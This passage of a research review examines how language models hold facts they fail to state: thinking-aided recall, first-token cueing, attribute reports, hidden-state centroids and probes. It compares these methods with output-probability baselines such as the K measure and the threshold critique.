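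Reversing a question usually makes recall harder but not recognition. Calderon and colleagues conclude from this that models hold the association in both directions. But the wrong options in the multiple-choice questions may explain part of the result. The reversed question about Love and Money asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question nearly rules out. The direct question has two of the band's other members among its wrong options, and they are harder to rule out. If this is typical, reversed multiple-choice questions are easier partly because their wrong options are less plausible.

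To pass this test, a model must answer correctly in more than half of eight attempts, with the options shuffled. Random guessing would pass less than 3% of the time. But a model that settles on one of the four options for a bad reason will choose it every time, and it will pass in about a quarter of cases.

### What thinking adds

GPT-5 had encoded 33.7% of the facts but could not recall them directly. With thinking, it recalled 64% of these, or 21.5% of all the facts. Across all the models specially trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of such facts, but only 5 to 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test.

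These simple facts need no chain of reasoning, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. It might just make answers more varied, so that a model more often gets at least one of eight attempts right by luck, but does not more often get nearly all of them right. Calderon and colleagues found that models with special training improved on both measures, which luck cannot explain. The Gemma 3 models from 4B up, which were only prompted to reason step by step, more often gave at least one right answer but became less consistent, so a good part of their benefit may well be luck. GPT-4.1, which also relied on a prompt, improved modestly on both measures.

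The model may instead work the answer out. A model that does not remember where the band Oasis played its first gig could reason that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club, and that new bands often played there. Calderon and colleagues think recall is the better explanation, because the facts are simple and because thinking helped much more with encoded facts. The second reason is less convincing than it looks because, as they acknowledge, a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Encoded facts may also start closer to the pass mark. A model that already answers three of the four questions needs less help to count as knowing the fact than one that answers none.

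Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking brings out answers to simple questions that models effectively can't retrieve without it, and they give more direct evidence about how it helps. First, the extra text gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the text contains. Second, the model writes down related facts, which make the answer easier to retrieve, much as a person might recall someone's name by thinking about where they met. But the final answer is more likely to be wrong when the model invents facts along the way. Selecting lines of reasoning that stated facts without inventing any made the models more accurate.

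Models trained to think don't necessarily think well when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four such models on trivia and search-engine questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. They don't need the instruction for mathematics or coding, but by default they did not do their best reasoning on these questions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers taught them to reason better when recalling facts. So some of the 12.2% of facts that GPT-5 had encoded but could not recall even with thinking might come back with better thinking.

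### Facts that a model can recall but does not use

A model can also answer a question wrongly even when it can recall, without help, the facts needed to answer it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), models must choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that fits both and a fact that rules one out. In one example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the deciding fact is that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. In separate questions, the researchers also ask the models about the deciding fact for each scientist.

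They tested four models, each with less and more thinking. In 36 to 80% of the cases where a model chose the wrong scientist, depending on the setting, it had answered both separate questions correctly. The highest figures need care because Gemini 3.1 Pro answered both questions correctly for more than 97% of items, so most of its few errors were likely to fall among those items. Knowing the facts still made a large difference. With less thinking, Gemini chose wrongly in 2% of cases when it knew both facts and in 19% when it missed at least one. Supplying the full profiles of both scientists removed every error in six of the eight settings.

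Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to a strong association that overrides the decisive fact. It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether the model failed to recall the fact while choosing or recalled it and gave it too little weight. More thinking cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but it barely helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse with it. A question that requires a model to combine facts is a poor test of whether it can recall each one.

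### Supplying the first token

Sok and colleagues gave the model the start of the answer, much as Freedman and Landauer gave people a first letter, whereas rewording and thinking leave the model to find the whole answer by itself. In their method, First-Token Cueing, the researchers split the correct answer into the model's own tokens and put the first one at the beginning of the model's response. The model then continues with greedy decoding. For example, if a model asked to name Saint Basil's Cathedral were about to start with "Mos", the cue would make it start with "Saint".

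They chose the first token because the model's uncertainty is greatest there. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer, then dropped sharply. Some drop is inevitable, because the start of a name limits how it can continue. Stronger evidence is that first-token entropy separated right from wrong answers almost as well as the average over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse.

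The researchers tested 16 open models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters on three sets of English questions. They left out single-token answers, since the cue would then be the whole answer. The cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of each model's errors, and more than 40% in 13 of the 16 models. It also made some right answers wrong. Without the cue, Llama 3.1 8B made 4,628 errors on 12,253 questions. The cue corrected 46.3% of these errors and made 5.5% of the right answers wrong, which raised accuracy from about 62% to 76%.

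A language model graded the answers, and it might have favoured responses that began with the right token. One of the researchers checked 200 of its grades and disagreed with 14. In 13 of these, the grader had rejected a correct answer. Nine of those 13 answers were given after a cue, so if anything the grader understated the cue's effect.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token of the answer alone corrected more errors than all longer cues combined. This fits the idea that the model's problem is starting the answer, although longer cues are hard to interpret because they reveal more of it.

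Other tokens in the same position did not help. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 percentage points on average. The most probable wrong token among Llama's candidates, which usually starts a wrong answer of the right type, lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points on questions where the correct token raised it by 9 to 23. The phrase "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference. So the benefit comes from the particular token and not from starting the response for the model. But these controls don't show whether the token helps the model remember the answer or guess it, because a correct token would work better than a wrong one either way.

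### Does the first token give the answer away?

A first letter can make an answer easy to guess, as in the example of Paris and the 1900 Olympics, and a first token can reveal even more. In the English questions, the first token averaged three to four characters, depending on the model family, and was sometimes a whole word.

The cue works partly, and perhaps entirely, by giving the model information. It helped more when the first token was longer, and it helped less in Russian, where the first token is often one letter, than in English or Spanish. Even a single character raised exact-match accuracy by 6 to 21 points, depending on the model.

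Sok and colleagues first checked whether a correct first token was already among the models' likely choices. They took the most probable first tokens that together held 95% of the probability and let the model complete each one. In 43% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, these tokens included a correct start that the model had not chosen. The cue corrected 54% of these errors, while picking the best of the model's own completions would have corrected 63%. In such cases the cue only selects among starts that were already likely. In the other 57% of errors, where the cue is most likely to work as a hint, the list contained no correct start. The cue corrected 40% of these errors, compared with 25% for the best of the model's own completions.

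If the cue worked only as a hint, it should help most when it points to a single answer. The researchers counted how many different answers in each dataset began with the same token. When the correct first token was missing from Llama 3.1 8B's list, the cue beat the best of the model's own completions by 8 points if only one answer began with that token, and by 15 to 16 points if two to 20 answers did. With more than 20, the advantage almost disappeared. This is some evidence against pure guessing, but unusual first tokens may belong to obscure names that the model never learned, which would also make those cues less helpful.

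The model can also correct most of the errors that the cue corrects by thinking instead. Sok and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B reason step by step 16 times without any cue and counted a question as solved if at least one attempt was right. It solved 77% of the errors that the cue corrected and 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. They treat this as equivalent to Calderon and colleagues' test for encoded facts, but it is considerably weaker. WikiProfile tests encoding with thinking switched off and requires more than half of the answers to be right. One success in 16 attempts can be a lucky guess, and step-by-step prompts made the Gemma models in WikiProfile more likely to be right at least once but less consistent. Easy questions would also produce some overlap, since both a hint and repeated attempts help most when there are few plausible answers.

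### Swapping the cues

The best evidence comes from a test in which right and wrong hints reveal about the same amount. If the answer to one question is Paris and the answer to another is London, the researchers try both "P" and "L" as the start of each answer, so each hint is right for one question and wrong for the other. This swap cancels out any effect of the token itself. Some tokens have an almost fixed continuation whatever the question ("Leon" tends to become "Leonardo"), and a model would look confident after them even if it had not learned the answer.

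The two questions come from the same dataset and ask for the same type of answer, such as a person, a place or a date. The wrong start cannot begin any accepted answer to the question. The correct start was not among the model's likely tokens. In the main comparison, the model had given the two starts probabilities within a factor of about 2.7 of each other.

Across four models, the cue with the correct start changed 60 to 83% of answers, and the cue with the wrong start changed 63 to 89%. A changed answer after a hint therefore shows only that the model was unsure. An experimenter who treated every change as a sign of hidden knowledge would mistake ignorance for knowledge about half the time.

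Sok and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the average entropy of its continuation, with lower entropy meaning higher confidence. Llama 3.1 8B continued the correct start more confidently in 66.7% of cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 65.0%, Qwen 2.5 7B in 64.2% and Gemma 3 12B in 60.0%. If the starts only conveyed an answer type and a first token, these figures should be close to 50%. Llama 3.1 8B also continued the correct start more confidently in pairs where it had originally answered both questions wrongly, so the effect does not come only from answers it could already give.

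This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but not a subtler one. A question about a French painter makes French names more plausible in general, and a model might continue "Pi" more smoothly than "Wil" for that reason alone. Koriat and Lieblich faced the same difficulty when they tried to separate memory for a word from knowledge of the kind of word that a definition suggests. Matching the two starts on prior probability should remove some of this advantage, because a model that gives French names a higher probability will already favour French beginnings. But the seven answer types are broad (one is "thing"), and a language model assigned them without a human check. With narrower types, the share of pairs in which Llama 3.1 8B favoured the correct starts fell slightly, from 72.2% to 68.8%. At least part of the preference probably reflects the particular fact, though nobody can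 say how much.

### From recognising a start to finding it

A researcher can use this preference to improve accuracy by giving the model one correct and one wrong start and always taking the more confident continuation. With this method, exact matches for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15.3% to 25.3%, compared with 30.1% when it received only the correct start. The gain for the 70B model was much smaller, from 26.9% to 29.5%, compared with 35.7% with only the correct start. This doesn't show that a model could use the preference without help, because someone has to know the correct answer to provide the two starts.

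Sok and colleagues therefore tried a search that does not require knowing the correct answer. For every letter from A to Z and every digit from 0 to 9, they took Llama 3.1 8B's most probable token beginning with that character and let the model complete the answer. At least one of the 36 resulting candidates was correct for 64.2% of the questions, compared with 50.0% for greedy decoding. Choosing among the candidates by the model's own probabilities raised accuracy only to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.0% from beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial answers at once. Choosing the continuation in which the model was most confident, regardless of how probable its first token was, lowered accuracy to 45.7%.

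The reason is that the correct start has to compete with the wrong one the model already ranks higher. On questions where greedy decoding had begun with the wrong character, the model continued the correct character more confidently than the median alternative 82.7% of the time, but more confidently than its own wrong start only 39.9% of the time.

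## Correct attributes without the answer

People who are stuck on a name can often say what the person does for a living, and sometimes how the name begins. To test a language model for the same ability, a researcher could take questions it has answered wrongly and ask for the correct answer's nationality, period, first letter or length. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from studies of wrong answers, vague answers and spelling.

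A model gets some attributes right just by understanding the question. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*, note that a model that doesn't know where someone was born usually names the wrong city, and one that doesn't know who wrote a book names another author. When Sok and colleagues forced models to begin their answers with a wrong token, most of the answers were still of the right type. A correct attribute is therefore evidence of partial knowledge only if it narrows down the answer further than the question does.

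*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "partial recall" differently, to mean that a model gives only one of a question's two documented answers, such as 26 and 27 August 1910 for Mother Teresa's date of birth. The best of 32 models gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions. A model that gives one of the two has still answered, so these results provide little evidence about what a model can report when it has no answer.

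### Questions about an unnamed answer

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses the example of who translated the play *Neel Darpan* into English. The expected answer is the Indian poet Michael Madhusudan Dutta. If a model can't name him, a researcher could ask for the translator's nationality. The model then has to look up the translator and then his nationality, without naming him. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and the unnamed translator is its bridge entity.

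Models often fail two-hop questions even when they know both facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models that could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday. For a held-out group of people, the same models consistently failed when asked "What is the birthday of X's friend?"

One possible reason is that the two lookups happen in sequence. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) traced them for a question that leads from the song "Imagine" to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. The hidden state at the song's title came to encode Lennon in the early layers, and the hidden state at the end of the question came to encode Ono in the later ones. A model that finds the first answer late may have too few layers left to look up the second.

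*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) offers another hypothesis. A model learns to output a name when asked for someone's spouse, and separately learns to take that name as input when asked where the spouse was born. The internal representation of the name that works as an output may not work as an input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites earlier studies in which models correctly retrieved the bridge entity, such as the spouse in the example above, but their higher layers often did not use it.

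So a model that can't give the translator's nationality may still know who he is. A model may be able to produce a person's name but be unable to give a property of that person until someone has named them, which is almost the reverse of what happens in people.

A correct nationality is also weak evidence, because the title *Neel Darpan* already suggests India. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) calls this kind of clue a shortcut, because the model can get the right answer from only part of the question, without looking up the bridge entity. Letting the model think first might help with the second lookup, but the model could then write down the translator's name, which would make the task ordinary recall. The paper excludes cases where a model writes out the intermediate answer.

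### Near misses and gaps

A model that answers "Chile" when the right answer is Argentina has the continent and the main language right. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) measured how close such wrong answers come to the right one inside the model. Rana asked four open models 2,256 questions, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" The questions had only 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so each answer was correct for many questions.

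At every layer, Rana recorded the hidden state at the end of the question, which is where the model starts to produce its answer. The answer centroid of Argentina at a given layer is the average hidden state of all the questions to which the model answered "Argentina":

centroid of answer a = (sum of the hidden states of the questions answered with a) / (number of those questions)

Each question counts towards the centroid of the answer the model gave, even if that answer was wrong. Rana built the centroids from questions about half of the subjects and tested them on questions about the other half. For each test question, Rana compared the hidden state with the centroids of all answers of the same kind, such as the 24 countries. Before comparing them, Rana rescaled the hidden states, because a few dimensions with very large values would otherwise determine every distance.

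In the early layers, the nearest centroid poorly predicts the answer the model will give. In Llama 3.1 8B, it matched the model's answer for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. All four models showed a similar jump from one layer to the next, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. Rana calls the layer where the jump occurs the onset layer.

The centroids also seem to affect the model's answers. Rana took wrongly answered questions and shifted their hidden states by the difference between the right answer's centroid and the given answer's centroid. Shifts late in the network produced the right answer in 83 to 97% of cases, compared with 2 to 4% for random shifts of the same length. But the shift itself specifies the answer, and shifts towards a third, unrelated answer worked nearly as well, so this is not evidence that the model knew the right answer.

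To find out which questions the model got wrong despite having some knowledge of the answer, Rana also asked each question as multiple choice, with the same four options in four different orders. A wrong answer is a near miss if the model picked the right option in at least three of the four orders, and a gap otherwise. The table gives the share of wrong answers that were near misses, followed by the AUROC of three scores for separating near misses from gaps.

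| Model | Near misses | Right answer's rank among centroids | Right answer's rank in the output | Confidence in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The centroid rank shows how close the right answer's centroid is to the hidden state at the onset layer, compared with the other candidates' centroids. Its median was 1 or 2 for near misses, depending on the model, and 4 to 8 for gaps. The output rank orders the same candidates by the probability of their first token. It separated near misses from gaps about as well, so on this test the hidden state added little to the output probabilities.

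Both ranks measure where the right answer stands among the candidates, so computing them requires knowing that answer. They show that the model holds information about the right answer, but they can't alert a user who doesn't know it. Confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's own reply, which requires no answer key. It is the only score that could alert such a user, but it was close to chance in two of the four models.

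Rana's figure of 6% for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, is close to chance. A model that guessed independently each time would pick the right option in at least three of the four orders about 5% of the time, and one that always chose the first option would never do so, because the right answer comes first in only one order. Llama 3.2 1B may therefore know more than its 6% suggests but be bad at multiple choice. Its AUROC of 0.82 is also uncertain, because it is based on at most a few dozen near misses.

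In the larger models, more than half of the wrong answers were near misses, well above the quarter that a model could get by always picking one arbitrary option. But a near miss doesn't require memory of the particular fact. A model might infer from the name Aníbal that the person comes from a Spanish-speaking country, which would bring the centroids of Argentina and Chile close together in the ranking. It could then choose Argentina from a list whose other options were Norway, Japan and Egypt.

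Rana did measure how much the wording of a question reveals about the model's answer. A predictor that used only the question's spelling identified the answer in 11 to 18% of cases, compared with 6 to 8% when Rana shuffled the answers among the questions. The centroids clearly contain more information than the spelling does, but Rana did not apply this control to near misses. The control also covers only spelling, so it doesn't rule out that a model might know someone was a Latin American writer without knowing the country. Multiple-choice questions with four neighbouring countries as options would better test whether the model recognises the fact itself.

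### Answers at a coarser level

A model can also express partial knowledge by giving a less specific answer, such as a decade instead of a date. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT when the professor Mark Bils was born, its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates were wrong, but the year was right. Standard grading counts these answers as completely wrong, although "1958" would have been correct.

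Yona and colleagues therefore added coarser answers to 12,452 questions about people, places and other entities. A model asked who wrote *The Adding Machine*, for example, can answer "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" or "a playwright". They also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation, which samples several answers and has a language model state what they have in common. If the answers share nothing meaningful, the model says that it doesn't know.

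The experiments used two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. Accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about five percentage points with greedy decoding, because the models nearly always gave a specific answer, but by nearly 20 points with aggregation. In the medium-sized model, aggregation reduced errors from 50% to about 36% and raised correct but coarse answers from about 5% to 20%. Another 7% of its responses amounted to "I don't know". By subtraction, exact answers fell from about 45% to 37%, so aggregation also lost some answers that greedy decoding had got exactly right.

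Aggregation helped most with obscure subjects. As subjects became less popular, exact accuracy fell steeply, while the share of answers correct at some level of detail levelled off. Yona and colleagues conclude that models know rare entities in less detail, which is plausible. But they also note that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, "Russia" is a good guess for the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name. Such guesses should work about as well for unknown people as for famous ones, so they would also make accuracy level off.

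Another reason to be careful about treating these answers as attribute reports is that the method finds the year by comparing several full dates, and the model might not give the same year if asked directly. Yona and colleagues suggest asking "In what year was Mark Bils born?" instead, but leave this for future work. Doing this for questions that the model had first answered wrongly would be very close to the missing experiment.

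More recent systems apply the same idea to long answers. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split a response into single claims and asked the model how confident it was in each. If its confidence in a claim was below a threshold, the model wrote vaguer versions, and the system kept the most specific one that met the threshold. For example, if confidence that someone was born in London was too low, the answer might say England instead.

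A fair comparison has to penalise vagueness, since a claim that says almost nothing is almost always true. Goren and colleagues measure the information in a claim by how many entities it rules out:

information = 1 − log(entities that fit the claim) / log(all entities of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database of facts, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores about 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, while "is a person" scores zero.

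In five models, including GPT-5.2, making doubtful claims vaguer worked better than deleting them. Goren and colleagues summarised the error rate across different amounts of retained information, and this measure fell by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on questions from other subjects. So models can often tell which details are doubtful and give a less specific claim that is more likely to be true. But the information score is based on comparing a claim with all the people in the database, so "born in England" scores the same whether the model remembered it or guessed it from an English name.

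Training can make models answer this way by default. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) fine-tuned a model to match the specificity of its claims to its confidence. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trained a model to drop its least certain details when a user asks for greater accuracy. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of its responses contained only verified facts, compared with none from the same base model without this training. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that a weak system could look trustworthy just by being vague, so it recommends reporting how specific the answers remain as well as how often the evidence supports them.

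### Why spelling differs from meaning

A model probably determines the first letter of a missing name differently from the person's nationality. It processes each token as a number from a list, and the number doesn't show how the token is spelled. The model has to learn that the token "Saint" begins with S, much as it learns that Elmer Rice was American. To report the first letter of a name it hasn't produced, it would have to settle on the name's first token and then recall that token's spelling.

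In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) studied where such information is located in 16 open models. They trained probes on hidden states from neutral sentences, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and from questions about the word, such as what its last letter is. To check whether the probes were just relying on simple regularities, they compared them with predictors that used only features such as the word's length and the set of letters in it.

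In all 16 models, probes could read a word's first letter, last letter and most frequent letter from the word's own tokens, even when the prompt had nothing to do with spelling. Much of this information was already in the embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The word's own tokens contained almost no information about its length beyond what could be predicted from its letters, but when the model had to give the length, a probe could read it just before the model answered. The models seem to work out length only when the task requires it.

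Asking the models a question also produced a second signal about letters in their later layers, and this signal was stronger in larger models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, probes recovered less information about the last letter from the point just before the answer than from the word itself, while in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 they recovered more. Larger models may therefore be better at reporting letters, although the probes can't show whether the models use this information.

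Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, found a similar unevenness in older models. A small network could predict a token's length fairly well from Llama 2 7B's embeddings, but it identified the letter at a given position only 51% of the time counting from the front and 42% counting from the back. They also concluded that models make poor use of this information when generating text. Their result for length does not contradict that of Acharya and colleagues, because Hiraoka and Okazaki used a more flexible classifier and didn't subtract what could be predicted from the letters alone.

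In all of these experiments, the prompt contained the word. When the answer is missing, the model can't read its spelling from the prompt, so the first letter has to come from the tokens the model is considering as a start. In the earlier example of Saint Basil's Cathedral, "Saint" and "St" together gave S a probability of at least 0.359, while the wrong start "Mos" had 0.312. Unless the remaining candidates raised M's total above S's, the most probable first letter was right even though the most probable first token was wrong. Nobody seems to have checked whether a model asked for the first letter would answer S in such a case.

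Attributes of meaning may be easier to reach. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) gave Llama models prompts about the atomic numbers of chemical elements and tried to read each element's group (its column in the periodic table) from the models' layers. Up to the middle layers, this worked about as well as with prompts that asked for the group, but in the later layers it worked much worse. Related attributes may therefore become available even when the prompt doesn't ask for them, then fade as the model prepares its output. However, the prompts named the elements, and Lei and Cooper studied only facts that the models knew well, so it is unknown whether the attributes of a missing answer also surface in this way.

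A correct last letter would be better evidence than a correct nationality that the model knows the name, because nationality is often easy to guess from the question and the last letter usually isn't. A wrong letter is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the name, because a model can know a name and still make a mistake about its spelling.

### Testing a model's attribute reports

A sound test would use only questions that the model fails, and would check independently whether the model has encoded the fact each one asks about. Calderon and colleagues compare facts that a model has encoded but can't recall to words on the tip of a person's tongue, so questions about such facts would be the natural ones to use. Failed questions about facts the model never encoded would serve as a comparison.

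The researcher would ask for the attribute in a new conversation, with thinking switched off, and discard any reply that names the answer. The model should give an attribute for every question. Otherwise it might seem to know more about some answers only because it was more willing to guess, as happened with people's illusory fragments of missing words. The researcher would also supply the right name and ask for the attribute again. If the model doesn't know that Dutta was Indian, its failure to give the translator's nationality doesn't show whether it knows who the translator was.

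The model's reports should then be compared with guessing. Shuffling the reports among questions of the same type gives one baseline, of the kind Koriat and Lieblich calculated for people's guesses. But a particular question can contain its own clues, such as a Bengali title, so a second baseline should come from a person or model that sees the full question but doesn't know the fact.

A model can also get an attribute right by describing its own wrong answer. If it names one American playwright instead of another, it can still give the correct nationality. Questions where the wrong and right answers differ on the attribute are therefore the most informative, though they still need the guessing baseline. For the Volvo B58, Gemma's preferred answer was BMW, which is German, so a reply of "Sweden" to a question about the maker's country could not have come from that answer. But almost anyone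 could guess Sweden from the word "Volvo" in the question.

Suppose a model fails to name the right person in answer to 1,000 questions, then gives a nationality for each person it failed to name. A guesser sees the same questions but doesn't know the facts.

| Type of failed question | Questions | Model gives right nationality | Guesser gives right nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and right answers share a nationality | 550 | 500 | 430 |
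| They differ, and the fact is encoded | 300 | 90 | 60 |
| They differ, and the fact is not encoded | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 620 | 520 |

The model reports the right nationality for 62% of the questions it couldn't answer, but 500 of its 620 correct reports come from questions where the person it wrongly named has the right nationality. On the other 450 questions, the model is right 120 times (27%) and the guesser 90 times (20%). This advantage comes entirely from encoded facts, where the model is right 30% of the time and the guesser 20%. When the fact isn't encoded, both are right 20% of the time.

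This pattern would be evidence of partial access, but not overwhelming evidence, because the gap of ten percentage points between the model's results on encoded and unencoded facts is about 2.4 times its standard error. The encoding test could also be imperfect. Facts that pass it may also be easier to guess, so the guesser's score has to appear separately for each group.

Someone without an answer key can't tell which reported nationalities are right, but can tell when a report contradicts the model's answer. Suppose the model gives a third, wrong nationality for 30 encoded and 30 unencoded facts among the 450 questions where the nationalities differ. Its reports then contradict its answers in 120 of 300 encoded cases and 60 of 150 unencoded ones, or 40% of each group. The correct reports would still show that the model had some access to the missing names, but on these questions a contradiction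 wouldn't help a user tell which facts the model holds.

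## Reading an unsaid answer from internal states

A model that gets both an answer and the answer's attributes wrong may still hold information about the right answer in its hidden states. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that a probe could often tell whether an answer was true from the hidden states at the answer's tokens. These probes transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills. Such a probe may detect only that an answer is false, so Gekhman and colleagues measured knowledge by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question.

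### Scoring answers in pairs

They call their measure K. For one question and one way of scoring answers,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

K is close to a per-question AUROC, except that a tie counts as a failure. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the study used only one.

For the Volvo B58 question, the six candidates received these scores:

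| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Gemma's verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma's verdicts rank "Volvo Buses" above BMW, BMW engines and Stellantis, but tie it with BMW Group. They rank "Volvo" above BMW engines and Stellantis, but below BMW and BMW Group. The correct answer therefore ranks higher in five of the eight pairs. The probe scores every candidate below 0.5, so a yes-or-no test with that cut-off would reject even the two correct answers. This doesn't affect K, which, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores.

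A model is defined as having hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can also use its hidden states.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the model's judgment of the answer. To get the third score, they showed the model a question and a candidate answer, asked it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and took the probability of "A" relative to "B". An external score they didn't try could still shrink the gap they found.

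### A thousand attempts at each question

Each question was about a person's spouse, a book's author, the company that made a product or the label that represented a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and collected one greedy and 1,000 sampled answers to each question. For the 64% of questions where these did not include the answer listed in the dataset, they added it by hand.

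The wrong candidates were therefore the model's own mistakes, which are harder to reject than random names. Servedio et al. (2025) criticise earlier work on truthfulness in hidden states for often using unrealistic synthetic data, which this design largely avoids.

The probe had a higher average K than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to K rising from 0.5 to 0.7, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The model's verdict was always the best external score, and Llama's gap was small mainly because its verdicts were good. Much of what Llama failed to generate could therefore be found by supplying the answer and asking Llama whether it was correct.

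In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it. If these all come from the 56%, the probe ranked the true answer first in about one in six of the questions the model always got wrong. The Volvo question is not one of them, because Gemma sometimes answered "Volvo". Also requiring the true answer to have a probability below 1% lowered the 9% to 7.2%.

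An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 attempts about 95% of the time, so the models were extremely unlikely to produce these answers. Luck is also unlikely to explain the probe's success. The researchers had about 315,000 graded answers to the questions about spouses, or more than 200 per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the correct answer first, though it would do so more often when a model kept repeating the same few names.

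### A verdict lost to a misplaced threshold

The strongest objection to claims of hidden knowledge comes from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, sets of logical premises and asked it whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

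This looks like a striking case of hidden knowledge, but most of the information was also in the model's output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues calculated a margin for each conclusion:

margin = log(P(YES) / P(NO))

A model that has to choose between the two words outputs "YES" whenever its margin is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, but those for valid conclusions tended to be higher, with an AUROC of 0.887. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model outputs "YES" for all four, but raising the threshold from 0 to 3.5 makes all four verdicts correct.

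Villuri and colleagues made this correction by fitting one threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data and testing it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and needed no fitting, though it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

Giving the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. Without them, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold, and with them it was almost exactly at the threshold. Accuracy rose to about 82%, although the margins separated valid from invalid conclusions only slightly better than before. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero.

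The probe's remaining advantage also shrank in larger models. Its AUROC exceeded the margin's by 0.076 in the 0.6B model, but by only 0.010 in the 4B model and 0.008 in the 8B model. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities.

### How far the objection reaches

This is a serious problem for any study that compares a probe with a model's literal yes-or-no answers. It does not explain the gap in K. Gekhman and colleagues' verdict score is the same kind of margin in another form:

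P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

If a model is too inclined to say that answers are correct, all its margins rise by the same amount, so their order stays the same. This shift could not break the tie between Volvo Buses and BMW Group or lift Volvo above BMW. K would not change even if the shift were different for every question, because it only compares answers to the same question. So Gekhman and colleagues' comparison of the verdicts with the probe in effect already allowed for a misplaced threshold.

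The threshold doesn't fully explain Villuri and colleagues' own results either. It accounts for the rise from 50% to 81%, but not for the difference in AUROC between 0.887 and 0.964, because AUROC also ignores constant shifts.

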